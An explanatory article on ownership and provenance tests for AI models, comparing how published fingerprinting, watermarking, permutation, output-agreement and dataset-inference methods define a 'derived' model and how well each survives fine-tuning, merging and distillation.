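# What counts as a derived model: the scope of ownership tests for AI models

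## What can one model take over from another?

An ownership test for AI models checks whether one model derives from another. The protected model is the one whose owner claims others have used it, and the suspect model is the one under examination. Owners want such tests because models are expensive to develop and easy to copy. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), while copying the finished file takes little more than a download.

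*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from 2024. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. The chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a business partner. In the second case, the team behind Llama3-V admitted that it had built on another group's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without attribution, and withdrew Llama3-V.

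In both cases, someone else had obtained the model itself. But a developer can also train a new model on an older model's answers or training data, or build it to the same published design. The scope of a test is the set of relationships it counts as derivation. Two tests with different scopes can give different results for the same pair of models even when both work correctly.

### How developers make and modify models

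A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and training adjusts them until the model makes fewer mistakes. The architecture is the plan of the network, such as how many layers it has and how the units connect. Most language models today use some version of the transformer architecture. Such a model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its outputs are the text produced by picking one token after another. Anyone who has both the architecture and the weights can run the model.

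Before training starts, software sets a model's weights to random values, called the initialisation, which are determined by a number called the seed. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that training does not entirely erase the effects of these values. They fed random tokens to untrained transformers and recorded which token each one ranked first. One model with 1.2 billion weights favoured token 23062 with seed 42 and token 20694 with seed 43. On the longest inputs, the seed 43 version ranked its favourite first about a tenth of the time, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Enough of this bias survives training for them to tell apart models that differ only in their seed. Initialisation therefore matters as evidence, because two developers working separately will not draw the same random values.

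Pre-training on a very large dataset turns the initialisation into a base model, which most later developers use as their starting point. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, adjusting the existing weights rather than starting afresh. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely; *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) gives the example of replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers. Pruning removes parts of the network that contribute little. Merging combines the weights of several models, usually as a weighted average. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) describes merges in which the second model's weighting is a fifth or two fifths of the first's.

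In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger model, by training on them. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights. Distillation can also take very little data. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by leading models.

Reuse of weights is routine and mostly legitimate. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A single IBM base model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants across five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with continued pre-training and 4% to quantised models. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation lists four relations between a model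 and its base: fine-tune, adapter (a small set of extra weights), quantised version and merge. All four involve reusing the base's weights. The list has no entry for a student or for a model built to someone else's design, so the family trees miss these relations.

### Weights, answers, training data and design

To take a model's weights, a developer needs the file that contains them. The owner may have published it, as with open-weight models, or someone may have leaked or stolen it. The copy carries a lot of evidence of its origin because it starts with billions of numbers identical to the original's, including whatever remains of the original's initialisation. An examiner with white-box access has the suspect model's weights and can compare them directly with the original's. With black-box access, the examiner can only send prompts and read replies, and has to infer copying from the suspect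 model's behaviour.

Taking the answers requires only an account with the owner's service, or a collection of answers that other users have posted. If the student starts from a new initialisation, comparing its weights with those of the owner's model will find no match. Its behaviour could still include mistakes or turns of phrase shared with the owner's model, or a pattern that the owner planted in the outputs. Behaviour is weaker evidence than weights because models can come to resemble each other for other reasons. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, warn that models trained on similar datasets can behave alike even when neither derives from the other. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, observed that some of their independently trained models behaved more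 alike than real derivatives did.

To reuse another model's training data, the taker needs the dataset, which may be public. Models partly memorise their training data and assign it a higher probability than comparable unseen text, so an examiner can test for that difference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, point out that a suspect model trained on a merely similar dataset can confound this test. Kuditipudi and colleagues test for the order in which the developer shuffled the data, which is specific to the training run rather than the dataset. Models memorise text from late in training better than text from early on, so the probabilities they assign rise slightly along that order. In experiments with Pythia, a family of open research models, this trend appeared in the model trained in the order under test but was close to zero in a sister model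 trained separately on nearly the same text.

Someone who collects a model's answers may also be collecting some of its training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) shows that models readily repeat examples from the later stages of their training, and that a base model trained on the extracted text recovers a meaningful part of the original's performance.

A model's design is the easiest thing to take. A technical paper or configuration file is enough to copy it, and the copy includes none of the original's learned weights. The suspect model will have the same layer count and dimensions as the original, but these prove little, because unrelated developers often use the same design. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) identifies six models that developers trained from scratch using the 7-billion-weight architecture of Meta's Llama.

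### Six suspects

Suppose a company owns a language model, P, which it made by fine-tuning another developer's open-weight base model. Six other models are suspected of being derived from P.

| Suspect | What its developer did | What it has from P |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fine-tuned a copy of P | The weights, and the design with them |
| B | Merged P with other models | A share of the weights, and the design |
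| C | Trained a student on P's answers, from a new initialisation | Answers, taken on purpose |
| D | Trained a model on a public dataset that happens to contain some of P's answers | Some answers, taken by accident |
| E | Built P's published architecture and trained it from a new initialisation | The design |
| F | Fine-tuned the same base model that P comes from | Nothing |

C and D are both output-trained models, meaning their training data include another model's answers. They differ in how much they took from that model and in what their developers knew. D's developer may never have heard of P, and may have downloaded a large web scrape that included conversations P's users had posted.

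F is P's sibling. Its developer took nothing from P and could even have finished before P existed, but the two models' weights resemble each other because both started from the same weights. Zhu and colleagues confirmed from the weights that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, derives from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2, which makes every other fine-tune of that base a sibling of Miqu. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of one parent share more traits with each other, on average, than either shares with the parent, although the traits they compared were entries such as licence, language and task, not weights.

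### What an ownership test returns

An ownership test looks for a trait such as a fingerprint or a watermark. A fingerprint is a trait the model already has, such as a statistical pattern in its weights or a habit in its replies. A watermark is a trait the owner deliberately plants in the model or in the text it produces, and can later check with a secret key. An owner can look for a fingerprint after a dispute has begun, but a watermark only helps if it was in place before the copying. Researchers use the two terms inconsistently. Liu and colleagues make this distinction and complain that the same technique, a secret prompt that triggers a set reply, has been published under both names. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for both kinds of trait when the aim is to identify the model.

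Whatever the trait, the test scores it and compares the score with a threshold. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), the owner keeps a private list of prompts, each with a target answer that differs from the model's normal one. The score is the fraction of prompts on which the suspect model gives the target answer. If the score reaches a threshold set in advance, the owner declares the suspect derived. The stated goal is to detect behaviour typical of the source model's family, not to prove that two files are identical.

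A raw score means little until one knows what unrelated models would get. Nikolić and colleagues send the same *T* random prompts to the protected model *f* and the suspect *g*, and compute how often the two choose the same next token:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right]$$

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test measures the suspect's agreement with a set of control models too. It returns a positive result only if the suspect agrees significantly more with *f* than with any of the controls. Across benchmarks of more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the pairs it flagged were real derivations, and it found 80 to 90% of all derivations.

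"Significantly" has its statistical meaning here. A statistical test tries to reject a null hypothesis, which in this setting is that the two models are unrelated in some stated sense. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is very small, either something very unlikely has happened or the null hypothesis is false.

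One of the tests by Zhu and colleagues shows where such a number can come from. Their null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are independent, which holds if the models started from independent random initialisations. The units inside a layer have no natural order: swap two of them, along with their connections, and the model's output stays the same. Which unit sits in which position is an accident of the initialisation. If two models started independently, unit 17 in one has no more in common with unit 17 in the other than with unit 903. The researchers compute the similarity *s* of the two sets of weights, then shuffle the units of one model *T* times and compute a similarity *s<sub>t</sub>* after each shuffle. The p-value is the rank of the real score among all the scores:

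$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : s_t \ge s\}}{T + 1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. Four descendants of Llama 2 all had p-values of 0.01 when tested against it, while four models with other origins had p-values between 0.26 and 0.98. Other statistics in the same work need no shuffling and gave the descendants p-values below 10<sup>-300</sup>. The calculation is valid whatever data the models were trained on.

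A p-value of 0.01 means that about one in a hundred unrelated models would score that low, not that there is a 1% chance the suspect model is unrelated. It also doesn't measure how much the suspect took from the other model. Kuditipudi and colleagues detected correlations that were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, yet with enough queries the p-values for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models were 10<sup>-8</sup> or lower.

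Rejecting a null hypothesis shows only that that hypothesis is false, and researchers choose different ones. Zhu and colleagues count a student with its own initialisation as independent of its teacher, while *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists distillation beside fine-tuning and merging as a way of modifying a model. This disagreement is about what the word "derived" should cover, so more data or a better statistic cannot settle it. Which of the six suspects should an ownership test identify as derived?

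## Which relationships do published ownership tests count as derivation?

Published ownership tests count A, the fine-tuned copy of P, as derived, and they don't count E, which has only P's published architecture. They differ on the merge (B), the student (C), the model that picked up some of P's answers by accident (D) and the sibling (F). The researchers set out to answer different questions. Some ask whether two models share a starting point, while others ask whether someone avoided the cost of training, stole a model or used private data.

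### What each test counts

Zhu and colleagues test whether the weights of two models, θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>, are independent:

$$H_0: \theta_1 \perp \theta_2$$

Zhu and colleagues treat only the initialisation as random. The training data, its order and every other choice form a fixed procedure that turns an initialisation into a finished model. Two models are therefore independent if they started from separate initialisations, even if their developers used the same data, and dependent if they share an ancestor. Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation that the test doesn't show whether two dependent models are parent and child or siblings.

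For Nikolić and colleagues, derivation means cheap customisation of an existing model. In their motivating example, a startup downloads a company's model, fine-tunes it and claims to have trained it from scratch. They also include prompt engineering and mixture-of-experts designs, which can reuse parts of an existing model in a new architecture, because these too cost far less than pre-training. Their null hypotheses involve neither cost nor origin. For each control model *i*, the null hypothesis is

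$$H_0^i: \mu \le \mu_i$$

where μ and μ<sub>i</sub> are the suspect's rates of agreement with the protected model and with the control. The researchers infer derivation from unusual similarity, and the inference sometimes fails. On their larger benchmark, the share of flagged pairs that were real derivations fell from 95% with 500 prompts to 92% with 2,000, because the extra prompts exposed similarities between models that do not derive from each other.

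Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 16 watermarking and fingerprinting schemes in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, which studies how a dishonest accuser could claim someone else's model. They count a model as stolen if it is an exact copy of the owner's model, a copy that the thief has refined, or a surrogate that the thief trained by querying the owner's model. They count a model as independent if its developer trained it independently for the same task, which leaves some models in neither category.

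In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) test whether a suspect model was built using the owner's private training data. They reason that every stolen model contains information from that data, however the model was stolen. The thefts they consider include querying the owner's model, distilling it, fine-tuning a copy, and training a new model from scratch on the stolen dataset. Classifiers tend to place their training examples further from their decision boundaries (where the predicted category changes) than unseen examples, so the owner checks whether the suspect model does this with the owner's training examples. In experiments on image datasets, revealing 50 training examples was enough for more than 99% confidence.

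Under their formal definition, the owner may reveal at most *m* examples and either proves, with a false positive rate below α, that the suspect's training used some of the private knowledge, or gets an inconclusive result. An inconclusive result does not clear the suspect. Maini and others extended the approach to language models in 2024, and *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) belongs to the same line of work.

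*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a public tool that compares sampled weights from models on Hugging Face. The tool returns one of eight verdicts: exact copy, quantised copy, fine-tune, same lineage (for heavier retraining), likely merge, same family but unresolved, no match, or insufficient evidence. The paper places distillation out of scope because a student need not share any weights with its teacher. A "no match" verdict for a student therefore gives no information about whether distillation took place.

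*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, which covers models that process images as well as text, gives every pair a single label:

$$f(M_v, M_s) \in \{0, 1\}$$

The label is 1 if someone obtained the suspect model *M<sub>s</sub>* from the protected model *M<sub>v</sub>* through unauthorised modification or distillation, and 0 if not. Modification includes fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and merging. No test of weights or outputs can check whether the modification or distillation was unauthorised, since a licensed fine-tune looks the same as an unlicensed one.

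### How the definitions apply to the six suspects

The table applies each definition to the suspects. "Undefined" means that the definition doesn't settle the case or places it out of scope. In practice, a test can still miss a relationship that its definition includes.

| Definition | A: fine-tuned copy | B: merge | C: student | D: accidental answers | E: reimplementation | F: sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
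| Zhu and colleagues: shared initialisation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nikolić and colleagues: cheap customisation | Yes | Yes | Undefined | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues: theft by copying or querying | Yes | Undefined | Yes | Undefined | No | Undefined |
| Maini and colleagues: use of private training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bin Adil and Aamir: reuse of weights | Yes | Yes | Undefined | Undefined | No | Undefined |
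| *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*: modification or distillation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undefined | No | No |

B is a merged model whose weights depend partly on P's, which is enough to meet Zhu and colleagues' definition. Merging takes little compute, so B fits Nikolić and colleagues' definition. The merged weights also keep some of what P learned from its owner's data, so B fits Maini and colleagues' definition too. The two most recent works name merging explicitly. Only Liu and colleagues leave the case open, because their refined copy starts from one source model and they don't discuss merging the source with other models.

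**The student (C).** Zhu and colleagues count C as independent because it has its own initialisation. Liu and colleagues treat training a surrogate on a model's answers as one of the standard forms of theft, and the multimodal definition explicitly includes it. Maini and colleagues count C as derived because P's answers pass on information from P's training data. Nikolić and colleagues want to catch "any form of model derivation that might violate licensing terms", which could cover a student, but every technique they name reuses the parent model itself. Bin Adil and Aamir exclude students.

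**The accidental answers (D).** Only Maini and colleagues clearly include D. Their scenario involves an adversary, but the owner has to prove only that the training used some private knowledge, directly or indirectly. They set no minimum amount and don't require intent. Zhu and colleagues exclude D because it has its own initialisation, and Nikolić and colleagues exclude it because its developer trained a new model instead of customising P. Liu and colleagues and the multimodal work both describe an attacker who queries the protected model. Neither definition covers a case like D, where the model learned from P's answers but its developer never queried P. *modelDNA* excludes D on the same grounds as C.

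**The sibling (F).** F and P have a common ancestor, so Zhu and colleagues count them as dependent. F does not count under the tests from Nikolić and colleagues and the multimodal work, which check whether the suspect came from the protected model, because F came from the base model. For Maini and colleagues, the answer depends on who makes the claim. F would not count if P's owner made it, because F's developer never used the private data with which P's owner fine-tuned P, but both F and P would count if the base model's developer made it. Liu and colleagues leave F undefined because it is neither a copy of P nor an independently trained model. The *modelDNA* tool can report that two models are related only at the family level, which does not settle whether F derives from P.

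Papers disagree even more sharply about a case outside the six, in which someone steals P's training data and trains a new model on it from a new initialisation. Maini and colleagues list this as theft, while Zhu and colleagues count the new model as independent of P.

### How negative examples set the scope

Researchers evaluate ownership tests on pairs of models that they have labelled as related or unrelated. If a test detects a relationship between two models labelled unrelated, they count the result as a false positive. Their choice of unrelated pairs can therefore change which relationships the test counts as derivation, even if the written definition stays the same.

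The choice of threshold can cause this. Liu and colleagues describe three ways for a judge to set it: take the highest score among independently trained models, take the lowest score among models extracted by querying, or average the scores of both groups. A suspect model that scores between the two groups counts as derived under the first rule but not under the second.

Measurements in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) show how much the threshold matters across generations. Shang and colleagues trained their test with parent-child pairs as positives and more distant pairs as negatives. In families of ResNet-18 image classifiers, a model's similarity was typically between 0.83 and 0.88 to its parent, about 0.55 to its grandparent, and about 0.4 to its great-grandparent. Unrelated models mostly scored below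 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 therefore admits only direct children, while 0.3 also admits later generations. If someone fine-tuned suspect A once more, the new model would count as derived from P at 0.3 but not at 0.7. Shang and colleagues have reason to want the stricter threshold, because one of the frauds they consider is passing off a model's grandparent as its parent.

The same positive result for two sibling models can be correct on one benchmark and an error on another. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B by pruning the same larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues label the two as dependent, and their test returned a value of about 10<sup>-70</sup> for the pair. Nikolić and colleagues list them as separate pre-trained models and give the 3B model as an example of a suitable control for the 1B model.

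The multimodal work also treats some related models as negatives. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both contain the language model Qwen3-8B, but their developers separately trained them to handle images. HuRef, an older fingerprint based on weights, gave the pair a similarity of 0.97. The benchmark treats this as a failure, although the score reflects a real relationship, since the language parts of both models started from the same weights. The new method, AttnPrint, is based on how a model relates text to images and gave 0.65.

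Bin Adil and Aamir exclude closely related models from their negative pairs. Zephyr, for example, is a fine-tune of Mistral 7B version 0.1 but also resembles version 0.3, and they argue that counting a match with version 0.3 as an error would penalise the tool for finding a true relationship. All 107 negative pairs combine models from different families, and the tool wrongly flagged none of them. This is good evidence about unrelated families, but it gives no error rate for siblings such as Zephyr and version 0.3. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) has the same limit, because it sets its threshold using 13 models from unrelated families. Its 95% confidence level refers to distinguishing derived models from unrelated ones.

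*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tests which base family a model belongs to. Its method matched all 76 derivatives in the test set, including merges, to the correct one of six families. Two fine-tunes of the same base belong to the same family, so this result doesn't show whether the method could tell a model's child from its sibling.

Some benchmarks deliberately include unrelated models that are hard to tell apart from derived ones. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) counts two models as unrelated unless they are identical or linked by derivation, however similar their architecture, training or performance. Its test uses multiple-choice questions that the protected model consistently gets wrong in the same way. It drops questions on which an unrelated "background" model often makes the same mistake, so the background model affects which questions form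 the fingerprint. In one comparison, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the original's answer to 39 of 40 such questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a later model from the same developer that the paper labels unrelated, matched on 10. Using a sibling as the background model would have favoured questions that separate siblings too.

Students also appear under conflicting labels. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), which attributes text to the model that generated it, treats a teacher and its student as two models to tell apart, such as Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B. Zhu and colleagues found matching layers in Llama 3.1 and a 4B Minitron model, which its developers had made by pruning the larger model. Similarly, Nikolić and colleagues list DistilGPT2 as a pre-trained model in its own right, while Zhu and colleagues label it as dependent on GPT-2 and obtained a value of about 10<sup>-63</sup>.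 Training a newly initialised model on GPT-2's answers would not produce such a value, so the result points to shared weights.

The label "distilled" is not enough to decide whether a benchmark should count a model as derived, because some students start from their teacher's weights, some from a third model's and some from a new initialisation. *SELF* (2025) compares three distilled DeepSeek models with the base models that supplied their starting weights. This tests whether the method recognises reused weights, but not whether it can identify the teacher.

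### One verdict or several?

The main argument for a single broad verdict is that a company that has spent millions on a model may lose customers to a distilled student just as it would to a fine-tuned copy. Maini and colleagues argue similarly that a thief always wants the knowledge in the training data or its by-products, whatever the method of attack. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* cites disputes of both kinds: the Llama3-V case, and Anthropic's public allegation that other developers had distilled its Claude models through its paid service. If the scope were limited to weights, a copier could also get around the test by training a student instead.

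The difficulty is that these relationships leave different evidence, as the multimodal work's own results show. Its single label needs two separate tests. AttnPrint examines the inside of the suspect model to detect modification. A second test, DistillTrace, looks for distillation by measuring how much confidence the suspected teacher assigns to the suspect's answers, compared with answers from unrelated reference models. Its null hypothesis is

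$$H_0: \theta_\Delta \le 0$$

where θ<sub>Δ</sub> is the typical difference between the two confidence scores. Rejecting it shows that the teacher favours the suspect's answers. It shows nothing about a shared initialisation, just as rejecting the hypothesis of Zhu and colleagues shows nothing about training on answers.

The two tests also differ greatly in reliability. At thresholds that allow 1% false positives, AttnPrint detected 96% of modified models, while DistillTrace detected 33% of students. Seven earlier fingerprints did no better than chance at recognising the students. A label of 0 is therefore fairly strong evidence that a suspect is not a modified copy, but weak evidence that it is not a student. Using both tests also increases the risk of false accusations. If each test wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, an owner who makes an accusation whenever either is positive could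 wrongly accuse up to 2% of them.

Separate verdicts also have a drawback, because finer categories are easier to confuse. The *modelDNA* tool identified the correct parent of Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2, but classed it as a quantised copy because the fine-tuning had barely changed the weights. This mistake is less serious than accusing an unrelated developer. Separate verdicts also preserve more information. An owner who cares only about lost value can still combine "fine-tune", "merge" and "student" into one category, but a developer who is told only that a model is "derived" can't tell which of the three they are accused of.

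## How much retraining can a copied model undergo and still count as derived?

Every definition in the last section covers suspect A, the fine-tuned copy of P, but none specifies how much fine-tuning a copy can undergo and still count as derived. A's developer could have trained it for an afternoon or for months. After enough training, A may behave differently from P, and its developer may have spent more on it than P's owner spent on P. Researchers have measured how long three traces of copying last during further training: the positions of units inside the network, the model's choice of next token, and a faint memory of the order of the training data.

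### The permutation test

The test by Zhu and colleagues relies on an accident of initialisation, namely which hidden unit sits in which position. Each block of a Llama-style transformer contains a layer of several thousand hidden units. Unit *i* multiplies the input *x* by two sets of incoming weights, *g<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>i</sub>*, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights, *d<sub>i</sub>*. The layer's output is the sum of what all *h* units contribute:

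$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} d_i\,\sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

Here σ is a fixed non-linear function. Moving a unit together with all its weights doesn't change the layer's output, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

Zhu and colleagues turn this into a p-value as follows. The software draws the initial weights of every unit in a layer from the same distribution, so a shuffled initialisation would have been exactly as likely as the real one. Ordinary training methods also treat all positions alike. If θ<sup>0</sup> is the initialisation, *A* the training process and π a shuffle of the units, then

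$$\pi(A(\theta^0)) = A(\pi(\theta^0))$$

Shuffling the finished model gives the same result as shuffling the initialisation and then training. An examiner can therefore produce many alternative versions of the protected model, each as likely as the real one, without training anything.

If the suspect model is independent of the protected one, it is no more likely to resemble the real version than any shuffled version, so the real version is equally likely to take any rank among them. The rank formula in the first section therefore gives an exact p-value for any measure of similarity. A badly chosen measure makes the test more likely to miss a copy, but it can't make false positives more common.

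The proof makes assumptions only about the protected model, so the owner doesn't have to trust the suspect model's developer. Neither the protected model's initialisation nor its training may treat units differently according to their position. The usual training algorithms meet this condition, but a method that set units' learning rates by position would not. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, requires a more general version of the proof, which Zhu and colleagues supply.

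Getting a p-value of one in a billion by shuffling would take about a billion shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster method. They pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. Unit 17 tends to pair with unit 17 if the models are related, while the pairing is random if they are independent. They then compute a rank correlation between the paired positions, which has a known distribution under the null hypothesis, and convert it directly into a p-value. They do this for each of a model's 32 layers and combine the results.

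The tests covered 21 public models that share the 7-billion-weight Llama architecture, which make 210 pairs. According to public documentation, the models belong to six family trees, and in 69 of the pairs both models come from the same tree. The tests identified all 69.

The most heavily retrained model in the set was Llemma, which specialises in mathematics. Its developers started from CodeLlama, a programming model that Meta had made by training Llama 2 further. Together, the two stages added 750 billion tokens of training, or 37.5% of the number Meta had used for Llama 2. The p-value for Llemma and Llama 2 was still below 2.2 × 10<sup>-308</sup>, where the researchers' software could no longer distinguish it from zero. A likely reason is that training adjusts each unit in its existing position and does not tend to make units swap positions.

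Behaviour changed much faster. Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' next-token probabilities, and CodeLlama's differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did. Anyone judging by this measure alone would have ranked CodeLlama, which is derived from Llama 2, as less closely related to it than two models that are not.

Similar training alone does not produce a match. The researchers trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same dataset with the same architecture, changing only the initialisation and the order of the data. After 18 billion tokens of training, the shortcut applied to their weights gave a p-value of 0.82.

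Without any retraining, A's developer could shuffle the copy's hidden units. This takes almost no computation and leaves the copy's behaviour unchanged, but the permutation test would then probably find nothing. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this situation. Each unit has two sets of incoming weights, *g* and *u*, which must be shuffled together to keep the layer's output the same. The second test pairs up the two models' units twice, once using the signals from the *g* weights and once using those from the *u* weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. If one model is a shuffled copy of the other, both pairings recover the same shuffle.

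The second test, which can also examine parts of a model separately, has not been proven to give exact p-values. Across the 141 unrelated pairs, however, its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. To see whether the test still worked after drastic retraining, the researchers took Vicuna 1.5, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2, and replaced one of its hidden layers with a new layer of twice the width, which they trained from random values to imitate the old one. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test linked the new layer to Llama 2 every time.

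### Agreement between answers

An examiner who can only send prompts has to rely on the suspect model's outputs. The test by Nikolić and colleagues uses the agreement rate μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the protected model produce the same next token. The prompts are short random passages with no obvious continuation, because any competent model will complete a famous quotation the same way.

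The control models used for the baseline should resemble the protected model in purpose and ability but clearly not be ancestors of the suspect. For a French-language model that writes code, good controls would be other French models, other coding models or, ideally, other French coding models.

Take an invented case with 1,000 prompts. The suspect agrees with the protected model on 620 of them and with the closest control on 540. Over both comparisons the agreement rate is 0.58. If the two counts were independent, the standard test for a difference between proportions would give

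$$z = \frac{0.62 - 0.54}{\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)}} \approx 3.6$$

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in the protected model's favour would appear only about 15 times in 100,000. The counts are not independent, though, because both come from the same prompts and the same replies by the suspect. If both models agreed with the suspect on the same 480 prompts, the suspect would agree with only the protected model on another 140 and only the control on another 60. A test based on those 200 prompts would give a *z* of 80/√200, or about 5.7. With less overlap, *z* could also fall below 3.6.

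Each comparison can pass by chance, and the risk adds up when there are many controls. Nikolić and colleagues use a standard correction, the Holm–Bonferroni method, to keep the overall risk at 5%. With ten controls, they sort the ten p-values and require the smallest to be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The test is positive only if every comparison passes. In the invented case, the closest control has the largest p-value, about 0.00015, far below its limit of 0.05.

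The result still depends on which controls the examiner picked. Suppose the examiner adds one more control, a sibling of the protected model, and the suspect agrees with it on 610 prompts. The *z* for that comparison is about 0.5 and the verdict becomes negative, although neither the suspect nor the protected model has changed. A poor set of controls can also cause false accusations. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real derivations) was 55% on their benchmark of larger models and below 10% on their benchmark of smaller and more varied models.

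The benchmarks contain 100 models with 1 to 4 billion weights and 531 with fewer than a billion. With the full sets of controls and 3,000 prompts, the test reached a precision of 90 to 95% and a recall (the share of real derivations that it finds) of 80 to 90%. More prompts raise recall, which rose from 56% with 500 prompts to 77% with 2,000 on the 531-model benchmark. But they also make small differences statistically significant. A suspect that agrees with the protected model on 57% of prompts and with the best control on 54% gets a *z* of 1.3 with 1,000 prompts and 2.3 with 3,000. Two developers who used similar training data could easily produce a gap of that size, which is why precision fell slightly as the number of prompts grew.

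Most derived models stay close enough to their parents for this approach to work. The true parent was the most similar candidate for 93% of derived models on one benchmark and 89% on the other. Nikolić and colleagues name heavy fine-tuning on large and diverse datasets as one cause of missed derivations. They expect this to be uncommon because it would cost nearly as much as training from scratch, but they don't estimate how much retraining would hide a parent. They also leave out developers who deliberately disguise a copy.

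*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* uses prompts containing text that pushes the protected model towards a target answer it would not normally give. On average across four model families, a derived model outscored an independent one about 99% of the time. The paper limits its mathematical guarantee to modifications that weaken the model's preference for the target answer by no more than a set amount. A copy retrained past that point would still be derived under the paper's definition, but the guarantee would no longer apply to it.

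Another limitation of agreement is that it can reveal a link between two models but not which came first, because swapping them leaves their similarity unchanged, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*. Their own method uses the probabilities that models assign to fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning on medical questions, for example, makes those questions and their answers more probable, and later models built on the result inherit much of the increase. On 25 small family trees, the method picked the correct parent for 74% of models, compared with about 13 to 17% expected from guessing. It requires the examiner to know what tasks the developers used for fine-tuning and to have every intermediate model. An examiner who doesn't know which model was the original base can estimate it with an additional procedure.

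### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues look for something more specific than similar behaviour. As the first section described, a model assigns slightly higher probabilities to text from late in its training than to text from early on. Their null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the protected model's training run. The owner takes a sample of training examples *x<sub>i</sub>*, each with its position *t<sub>i</sub>* in the run, and obtains the probability μ<sub>β</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*) that the suspect assigns to each. Some texts are simply easier to predict than others, so the owner divides by the probability from an unrelated reference model, μ<sub>0</sub>. The statistic is the rank correlation ρ between the results and the training order:

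$$\phi = \rho\left(\left\{\log \frac{\mu_\beta(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)}\right\},\ \{t_i\}\right)$$

If the owner shuffled the training data at random, every order was equally likely, so the p-value follows by the same reasoning as in the permutation test. An unrelated model was not trained on data in that order, so it can correlate with the order only by chance. The reference model cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold.

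The experiments cover models that developers made by ordinary fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and averaging several fine-tuned versions. The evidence of derivation was weakest for three fine-tunes of a small Pythia model, with p-values above 10<sup>-5</sup>. Retraining had also made these models much worse at predicting the kind of text used in pre-training. Their average error, or loss, was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for their base model.

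Long retraining on good data weakened the trace of the original training order but didn't remove it. The researchers tested two versions of OLMo, an open research model with 7 billion weights, for the order of the first pass through the data. For one version, the p-value was below 10<sup>-10</sup> after 544 billion further tokens of training. For the other, the p-value was below 10<sup>-4</sup> after 2.3 trillion further tokens, and that test used 256 million tokens of queries, four times as many as the first.

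Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to detect a model from its text alone, without prompting it. They counted how many eight-token sequences in the text also occurred in each batch of training data, then checked whether matches became more common towards the end of the training run. They used the first 100,000 batches of a Pythia model's training as the run to test for, and treated later versions of the same model as retrained copies. The table gives the median p-values for 19.2 million tokens of text.

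| Further training, as a share of the original run | Median p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.04 |
| 43% | 0.29 |

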